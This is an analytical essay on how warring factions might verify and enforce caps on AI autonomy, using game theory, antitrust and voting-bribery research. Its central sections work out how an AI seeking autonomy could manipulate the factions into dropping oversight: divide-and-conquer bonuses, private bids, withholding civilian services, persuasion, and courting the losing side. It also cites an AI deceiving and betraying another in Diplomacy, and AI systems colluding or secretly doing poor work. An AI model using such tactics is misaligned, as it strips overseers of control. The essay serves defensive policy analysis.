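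If a faction stops reading an AI's reasoning or keeping logs of its work, there may be no outside evidence of the change until something goes wrong. An enemy would probably have to rely on a spy or a defector to discover it, as the West did with Biopreparat. Far fewer people might know about it than the thousands who worked in Biopreparat's laboratories, since switching off a log takes perhaps one engineer.

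In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for an army to prove that a person had ordered an attack. The control station would record what the operator saw and did, then compute a *hash* from the recording, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the recording. The army would keep the recording secret but seal the hash where even the army could not change it. If investigators later asked about an attack, the army would have to produce a recording that matched the hash.

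Letting investigators see the records of only those attacks they had reason to question would reveal much less than an open inspection. But it would prove a violation only after the fact, and an army could leave an attack out of the records and deny making it. A recording can also show that an officer pressed a button without showing that the officer had time to think.

More recent proposals would put the evidence in the chips. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with an added processor. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and restrict what the chip could do later. A sealed case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. In principle, such a chip might confirm that an AI had run with its monitoring switched on, which no satellite could do.

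Each enemy would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every chip could carry two of these processors, one from each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Alternatively, each bloc could make the sealed cases for the other's chips. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

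Even with this system, a government could stockpile ordinary chips or make new ones in secret, and someone who broke into a single device might copy a powerful model out of the system. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could expand fairly quickly but a high degree of assurance would take time. Factions already at war would have to use the chips they had and would be unlikely to open their chip factories to each other's inspectors, so governments would need to set up the system before the war.

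Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that an AI could do the inspecting, though they call the idea speculative. It would examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the work complied with the agreement, much as the missile sensor did. The owners could then erase the AI, so it wouldn't retain the secrets it had seen, as a human inspector would. But both factions would have to trust the inspecting AI, and their problem is that they don't trust the AI they want help from.

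### Sabotage as a punishment

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are better known for proposing a way to punish a rival without copying what it did. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

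A state would first spy on its rival, then covertly sabotage the training of the rival's AI. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, then bomb them, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is already easy enough to deter an attempt at dominance. Hackers can disguise damage to a training run as an ordinary fault, and missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in.

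Sabotaging the cheat's AI would avoid the worst feature of the punishment in the repeated game, because the injured faction would not have to free an AI of its own. But sabotage deters only if it leaves the cheat worse off than obedience would. If it only restored even odds and removed any further risk of catastrophe, the cheat would gain an extra 22 in the first round and still get 50 in each later one, so it would lose nothing by cheating. If sabotage instead cut the cheat's chance of winning to 30 percent in every later round, the threshold would fall from 0.64 to (72 − 50) ÷ (72 − 30), or about 0.52.

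Hendrycks and colleagues say that states would have to work to maintain such a standoff. In their view, each state should make clear in advance what it would attack and in what order, so that its rival does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. Governments should also build data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to give states a reason to accept inspections.

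Critics doubt that a government could tell when a rival had crossed the line, or limit its attack to damaging computers. Katzke and Futerman had already treated attacks on data centres as one of the main dangers of an AI race, because such attacks could start a war between nuclear powers. As Gan notes, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pointed out in 2025 that advances in technology could make deterrence temporary. If AI comes to need fewer chips, for example, a project will be harder to find and disable.

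Sabotage would be least useful against the concessions that are easiest to hide. A data centre that an AI controls is a fixed target, although copies of the AI might survive elsewhere. An AI that already runs on thousands of drones and field computers has no single site to attack, and an enemy that has stopped monitoring its AI gives no sign that would prompt an attack.

War also makes it harder to enforce the cap by threatening to attack data centres. Two countries at peace can make that threat because they normally leave each other's data centres alone, but factions at war would want to destroy each other's AI systems whether or not anyone had broken the cap. The threat would deter violations only if each side spared an AI that its enemy kept under supervision, even while that AI was helping the enemy to win.

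## How an AI could tempt one side to defect

Both sides want the AI's help, so an AI that wants more autonomy can promise something extra to whichever side breaks the cap. This makes cheating more rewarding, so the threat of retaliation or sabotage becomes less of a deterrent.

Suppose the factions are in the stag hunt described earlier. Each gets 50 if neither grants a concession and 20 if both do. If only one grants a concession, it gets 48 and its enemy gets 12. The AI now promises a bonus worth 3 to any faction that grants a concession alone.

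| | B withholds | B grants |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 50, 50 | 12, 51 |
| **A grants** | 51, 12 | 20, 20 |

Granting is now better for A whatever B does. A gets 51 instead of 50 if B refuses, and 20 instead of 12 if B grants. The same is true for B, so both grant and each falls from 50 to 20. The AI gets concessions from both sides and owes no bonus, because neither faction granted alone.

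The bonus could be more effort. If the AI promised to work hard enough to raise the lone grantor's chance of winning from 80 to 85 percent, the payoff would be 0.6 × 0.85 × 100 = 51.

This is a *divide-and-conquer offer*. Its terms for each party depend on what the other does, and each accepts even though both would be better off if both refused.

### Customers and voters who sell out cheaply

The economists Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley described a similar trap for customers in 1991. A monopolist might pay its customers to promise never to buy from a newcomer. Critics had argued that the payments would be too expensive, because customers lose more from a monopoly than the monopolist gains. Suppose each of three customers would lose 9, and the monopolist would gain 7 from each. Paying all three would cost 27 and bring in only 21. But if a newcomer needs at least two customers to cover its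 costs, the monopolist has to pay only two. That costs 18 and still brings in 21, because the third customer is stuck with the monopoly too.

Segal and Whinston showed in 2000 that the monopolist can do even better by approaching the customers one at a time. The first customer knows that if he refuses, the monopolist can still profitably pay the other two to sign. He would gain nothing by refusing, so he might as well sign for a token sum. The second is in the same position, because the monopolist could get the last signature it needs from the third.

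*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 2000), a reply to Segal and Whinston, emphasised that such contracts are normally too expensive and are profitable only under limited conditions. One is that a newcomer can't survive on a few customers. The factions' situation satisfies an even stricter version of this condition, since a single grant is enough to break a cap.

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, applied the same reasoning to committees. A developer wants to buy a green area that three neighbours own together. The sale needs two votes and would make each neighbour $10,000 worse off. The developer offers each of them a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. A neighbour who expects the other two to vote the same way can't change the result, but gains a penny by voting yes. One who expects them to split would cast the decisive vote, and the $10,000 would cover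 the loss. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays three cents in total.

Talking to each other beforehand wouldn't help the neighbours, because each would still do better by voting yes whatever the others had promised. But the trick fails if the sale needs all three votes, because each yes is then decisive and the developer has to pay $30,000.

The factions are more exposed than the neighbours, because either of them can break the cap alone. They could protect themselves by arranging that neither can make a concession without the other, like a safe with two keys. Chips containing a processor from each bloc might do this for control of computing resources. But neither side seems likely to let its enemy veto how its air defences work.

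An AI that could not make its bonus depend on the enemy's choice would have to pay something. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) illustrates this with two people who each lose 1 if both act, while a person who acts alone loses 2. Paying each of them 1 is enough if both expect the other to act, but either might refuse for fear of being the only one. If one of them gets 2, that person has no reason to refuse, and the other can then safely act for 1. The example is based on a result from *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal 2003), which studies what happens when someone making such offers can treat people differently.

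In the stag hunt, the AI could give A slightly more than 2 for granting, whatever B did. With A granting, B would get 12 by withholding and 20 by granting, so it would grant without being offered anything. The AI therefore needs to tempt only one faction, provided that the other knows about the offer.

These results assume that the factions choose once. If they instead face the same choice in every campaign, and any grant ends the cap for good, a faction that takes the bonus of 3 gains 1 now and loses 30 in each later campaign. It would accept only if it valued the next campaign less than about 3 percent as much as the present one. For a bonus of 30, the threshold is about 48 percent. A small promise should therefore fail in a long war between patient enemies. Such a promise is more dangerous if the concession could decide the war at once, or if one side doesn't expect to survive until the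 next campaign.

### Whether the factions would believe the AI

A faction also has to believe the promise. If it is sure that its enemy will withhold, and it thinks there is a probability q that the AI will keep its promise, granting is worth 48 + 3q, which is more than 50 only if q is above 2/3. If the AI promises a bonus of 30 instead, granting is worth 48 + 30q, and q only has to be above 1/15, or about 7 percent.

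A faction is easier to tempt if it doubts that its enemy will keep the agreement. If it sees a 10 percent chance of the enemy granting anyway, it will accept the bonus of 3 once q passes 37 percent. False reports that the enemy has already defected are therefore also a danger.

Larger promises may be harder to believe, so the AI gains by exaggerating only if the promised bonus grows by a larger factor than the faction's belief in it shrinks. In a single choice with a trusted enemy, the bonus multiplied by q, the probability the faction gives the promise, has to exceed 2. A bonus of 3 that the faction believes with probability 1/2 has an expected value of 1.5, so it fails. If a promise ten times as large is also ten times less believable, its expected value is still 1.5. But if the faction gives the promise of 30 even one chance in ten, its expected value is 3 and it works.

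A government could refuse to consider any promise above a certain size. It would lose some honest offers, but an AI could no longer tempt it more easily by making an absurd promise instead of a modest one.

An AI can also promise only what it could plausibly deliver, so one that controls money or has already won battles can promise more than one that depends on its owner for electricity. An AI that wants people to believe in a large bonus also has reason to show how much it values the concession, whereas a shopper does better to hide his interest.

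Even an honest AI would have trouble proving that it meant to deliver the bonus. If the offer works as intended, both factions grant and no bonus is due, so an AI that never meant to deliver one can make the same promise. A faction that did grant alone might still not get the bonus, because the AI could claim that the enemy had granted too, and the faction might need months to find out whether that was true.

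As Shulman suggested, the faction doesn't need to trust the AI if the AI delivers benefits immediately. But a gift doesn't change the faction's choice. If the AI gives it intelligence worth 5, the faction is 5 better off whether or not it grants the concession. A gift can show what the AI is able to do, but to get a concession the AI has to offer something in exchange for it.

An AI could tempt one side to defect in small steps. An army might drop its approval requirement for an hour on one stretch of the front, in return for the position of one enemy battery. Neither the army nor the AI then has much to lose if the other cheats, and each exchange makes the next one easier to accept. These exchanges require more of the AI than the promise in the table does, because if both factions accept, it has to deliver to both. They are probably also the more realistic danger, since a commander could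 agree to one without believing anything the AI said about the future.

### Sealed bids and a minimum price

The AI can also make cheating more attractive by choosing how it receives the factions' offers. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues explain in *Bidding rings and the design of anti-collusive measures for auctions and procurements* that bidding rings survive open auctions more easily than sealed ones. In the earlier example, three collectors value a painting at 200, 180 and 130, and the seller will accept 100. In an open auction, the ring lets the collector with the 200 valuation bid alone. If the collector with the 180 valuation cheats by bidding 101, the first collector hears the bid and can go as high as 200, so the cheat gains nothing.

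Now suppose the seller asks for sealed bids and the winner pays what he bid. The ring profits only if its keenest member bids close to 100. The member who values the painting at 180 can then bid 101, win and gain 79. If he bids through an agent, the others may never learn who cheated them. Kovacic and his coauthors therefore advise sellers who suspect collusion to use sealed bids.

An AI that followed this advice would ask each faction for its offer in private. If a faction had to make its offer in public, its enemy could match it immediately, so going first would bring little advantage.

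Secrecy can weaken the AI's own promises, though. The AI that paid A slightly more than 2 got B's concession for nothing, but only because B knew that A had a reason to grant. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) found that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone can see them. In their model, such offers fail when each party sees only its own, if a party that gets an unexpected offer doesn't revise its beliefs about what the others were offered. A bonus that depends on the enemy's choice, like Dal Bó's bribes, avoids this problem because each faction then prefers to grant regardless of what it believes about the other.

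The AI might therefore do best to announce its promises publicly and receive replies in private. The public announcements would give the factions some warning of what it was trying to do.

A seller can also protect itself with a minimum price. A successful ring can push the price down only to that minimum, so the higher the seller sets it, the less the ring gains. The AI could similarly refuse all help to any faction that grants nothing. If neither faction needed the AI except to match its enemy, both could ignore the refusal and keep their 50.

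The refusal is more serious if the factions depend on the AI for ordinary work, such as running hospitals or supplying civilians. Suppose this work contributes 5 to each side's payoff when neither grants. If the AI stops doing it for any faction that keeps the cap, mutual withholding is worth only 45 to each side, while a lone grantor keeps the help and still gets 48. Granting is then better whatever the enemy does, even though the AI has offered no bonus. The factions could reduce this risk by keeping another way to do the work.

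### Which side to approach

The AI could usually tempt the losing side with a smaller bonus, since that side accepts greater risks. For example, at a 65 percent risk of catastrophe, a losing side that could raise its chance of winning from 20 percent to 50 percent would need a bonus of just over 2.5. A leading side that could raise its chance from 80 percent to 90 percent would need more than 48.5.

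Research on the order of negotiations gives less clear advice. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* (Reisinger, 2017) models someone bargaining with two parties in turn, one of which is the stronger bargainer. It is often better to start with the weaker bargainer if a deal with one party benefits the other, but the model favours starting with the stronger if a deal with one harms the other, as a concession would in a war. A strong bargainer is one that can hold out for better terms, which is not necessarily the side that is winning the war. But a government facing defeat in a month is likely to be weak in both respects. Reisinger's result would then favour starting with its rival, whereas the arithmetic above favours starting with the losing government.

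The arithmetic seems the better guide here, because Reisinger's model concerns how two parties divide the gains from a deal, while the AI needs to find any faction that will break the cap.

### AI systems as persuaders and negotiators

An AI that could talk a leader into trusting it could tempt that leader to defect with a smaller bonus. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

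The AI systems moved people's agreement with a British policy position by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved it by about 8. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

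A shift of 13 points in a leader's confidence could change the leader's choice in the stag hunt. A leader who was 60 percent sure that the AI would pay the bonus of 3 would refuse the offer, but one who was 73 percent sure would accept. However, the experiments measured agreement with a policy, not trust in a promise, and the people in them had little at stake and no advisers. A president would also know that the AI stood to gain.

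Hackenburg and colleagues also found that an AI limited to messages of about 51 words, and made to take about 92 seconds over each, was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Its usual advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Factions could impose a similar limit on any conversation about an AI's own permissions, but the AI would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

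The board game Diplomacy offers evidence about bargaining between rivals. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Their promises are not binding. In 2022, Meta reported that its AI system Cicero had scored more than double its human opponents' average over 40 online games. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), a study of about two dozen further games, concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and had limited skill at persuasion and deception.

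Newer models appear to be more willing to deceive. In 2025, Alex Duffy of the media company Every had leading language models play Diplomacy against each other. In one game, OpenAI's o3 tried to stop Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from winning by persuading Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to change sides. o3 promised Claude a four-way draw, which Duffy's rules did not allow. After Claude switched, o3 betrayed it and won.

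This resembles the danger the factions face, since one party broke up an alliance with a promise it could not have kept. But it was a single game in which the victim was another AI, and o3 was competing for territory itself instead of selling help to two rivals. The losses were also confined to the game, whereas a faction that changed sides could lose everything permanently.

### What AI advisers might recommend

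A government that received an offer from one AI might ask another for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what 15 models choose in 1,535 invented dilemmas, many with high stakes. In one, a defence minister must choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to deploy them quickly, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them.

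Each model normally played against a copy of itself. The models reached the best joint outcome 61 percent of the time, but the rate varied with the type of game:

| Game | Best joint outcome, average of 15 models |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |

The choice of model mattered even more. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2 percent. Two factions advised by different models could therefore get opposite advice about the same cap.

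The presentation of the problem also mattered. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models did about 11 points worse on average in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose the self-interested option in the prisoner's dilemma about 91 percent of the time. An AI adviser might be more likely to recommend granting the concession if a general gave it only a payoff table.

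Nobody in these tests tried to tempt the players, so the scores don't show how well a model would resist an offer or how skilfully it would make one. The models also had nothing to gain from either answer, whereas an adviser that was a copy of the AI making the offer, or that shared its goals, might gain a good deal.

### Rewards for reporting an offer

The factions could reward each other for reporting the AI's offers. Governments use a similar method against cartels. Under a leniency programme, a member that confesses and gives evidence against the others gets a reduced fine or none at all. The United States strengthened its programme in the 1990s, and Australia, Brazil, Canada and the European Union were among those that then introduced or expanded their own, according to Kovacic and colleagues. The factions' agreement is itself a kind of cartel, but here the rewards would be meant to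 protect it, by breaking up any secret deal between the AI and one faction.

Giancarlo Spagnolo argued in *Divide et Impera* (2004) that governments should go further and use the fines on the other members to pay the first one that reports the cartel. A company might then decide not to join a cartel at all, for fear that its partners would turn it in for money.

Laboratory evidence supports rewards more clearly than leniency alone. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), participants acted as firms that could agree on prices. Leniency discouraged people from forming cartels but made those that survived more stable. When people could earn a reward by reporting a cartel, prices fell to the competitive level.

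If the AI promises a bonus of 3, a faction that trusts both the AI and its enemy gets 51 by granting and 50 by refusing. A reward worth slightly more than 1 would persuade the faction to refuse and report the offer. The enemy would have good reason to provide that reward, because it would otherwise be left with 12. It could give up to 38 without ending up worse off, so rewards could in principle outweigh any bonus below 40.

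Such rewards would raise the same problems as other payments between enemies. A faction could also abuse them, as members of the stamp ring abused theirs, by inventing offers or provoking the AI into making them. The factions would need hard-to-forge evidence, such as messages signed with a code only the AI had.

A report might also frighten the faction that receives it. In the stag hunt, each side withholds only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the other will too. If A reports an offer, B learns that A has refused one offer but also that the AI is trying to tempt A, so B may wonder whether A will refuse the next. Regular reports of small offers might cause less alarm than a sudden report of a large one.

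To deter the AI from making offers, the factions would also have to penalize it whenever one of them reported an offer. Suppose the AI values a concession at 100 and would lose 400 if both factions stopped using it. It would then make an offer only if it thought the chance of being reported was below 20 percent. But each faction would be tempted to keep using the AI while its enemy gave it up. The factions would therefore need a separate agreement to carry out the penalty, which the AI could also try to get one of them to break.

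### Telling each other about offers

A shared channel on which each faction disclosed every offer it received would cost less than rewards, but whether it would help depends on what the AI offers. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008), an experiment based on the 1991 theory, had participants play a seller and the customers it wanted to lock into exclusive contracts. When the seller had to offer every customer the same terms, the customers faced a stag hunt. Letting the customers talk, without binding promises, helped them refuse the contracts and led the seller to offer better terms.

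Talking to each other did not protect customers when sellers could offer them different terms. Sellers used divide-and-conquer offers more often when customers could communicate, and they succeeded in excluding competitors more often than when everyone got the same terms. But making the offers secret reduced sellers' power to exclude competitors profitably.

A disclosure channel could help the AI. If A tells B that it has received an offer worth accepting no matter what B does, B will want to grant a concession too. Without the channel, B might have kept withholding, and the AI would have won one concession instead of two. The factions would do better to combine disclosure with a way to make accepting the offer unattractive.

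The models that Cobben and colleagues tested had a similar problem in the game of chicken. Messages between the players and binding contracts both improved results overall but backfired in chicken, where a model that learned the other player would swerve often drove straight. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. The most successful remedy was a trusted mediator that gave each player a private recommendation, which raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. The models were told to assume that the mediator was trustworthy, but two warring factions would have to find a trustworthy one.

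### Penalties agreed beforehand

Dal Bó's voters can protect themselves by agreeing, before anyone offers a bribe, that those who vote yes will pay those who vote no. The larger the payment, the more a briber has to spend. The agreement works only if the voters can afford the payments and someone can enforce them. Dal Bó suggests that political parties exist partly to discipline their members in this way.

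The factions could each leave a deposit with a neutral country and lose it if they grant a concession. With a deposit worth 10, a lone grantor in the stag hunt gets 38 instead of 48. If both grant, each gets 10, which is less than the 12 a faction gets by withholding while its enemy grants. Each faction therefore does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so it no longer has to trust its enemy. Any deposit above 8 would have this effect.

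The AI could still break the cap by promising more than 12 to a faction that granted alone and more than 2 to each if both granted. But this would no longer be free, because the AI would have to pay the second amount.

Deposits have an advantage over fines, because a defeated government can't refuse to pay what it has already handed over. But the factions would have to make their deposits while both could still afford them, and a faction that was losing might value the money much less than a chance of survival. The neutral country would also have to decide whether a faction had broken the cap. The deposits would deter nobody if it couldn't tell, and each side would suspect it of favouring the other.

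### Competition among AI systems

The factions might also protect the cap by finding another AI that would help them under supervision. Suppose a faction that grants autonomy to one AI now has a 60 percent chance of winning instead of 80, because its enemy has a capable supervised AI. Granting alone is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36, and the side that withholds gets 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 24. If both grant, each still gets 20.

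Withholding is now better for each faction whatever its enemy does, since it yields 50 instead of 36 if the enemy withholds and 24 instead of 20 if the enemy grants. To tempt a faction into granting alone, the AI would have to offer a bonus of more than 14 instead of 2. A supervised alternative protects the cap as well as the deposits did, and it doesn't require a neutral country. But it works only if the supervised AI can compete. If human approval made it too slow, the lone grantor's chance of winning would climb back towards 80 percent.

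It also depends on the AI systems not cooperating with each other. They could all refuse to work without more autonomy, or the supervised system could secretly do its job badly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with a temporary price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models also arrived at high prices, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices were.

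Prices in these simulations were public, so each program could respond to a competitor that undercut it. AI systems working for opposite sides in a war might not be able to see what the others had agreed to accept. That would make it harder for them to keep colluding, for the same reason that the factions would struggle to keep a cap on their offers. Copies of one model might still collude, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do. Claude Opus 4.5's record of cooperating with its own copies is reassuring if the copies are advising two governments on arms control, but less so if they are selling their own services to rival factions. Two factions that wanted competition would have to choose systems that different companies had trained in different ways, and even then they could only guess whether those systems had reason to work together.
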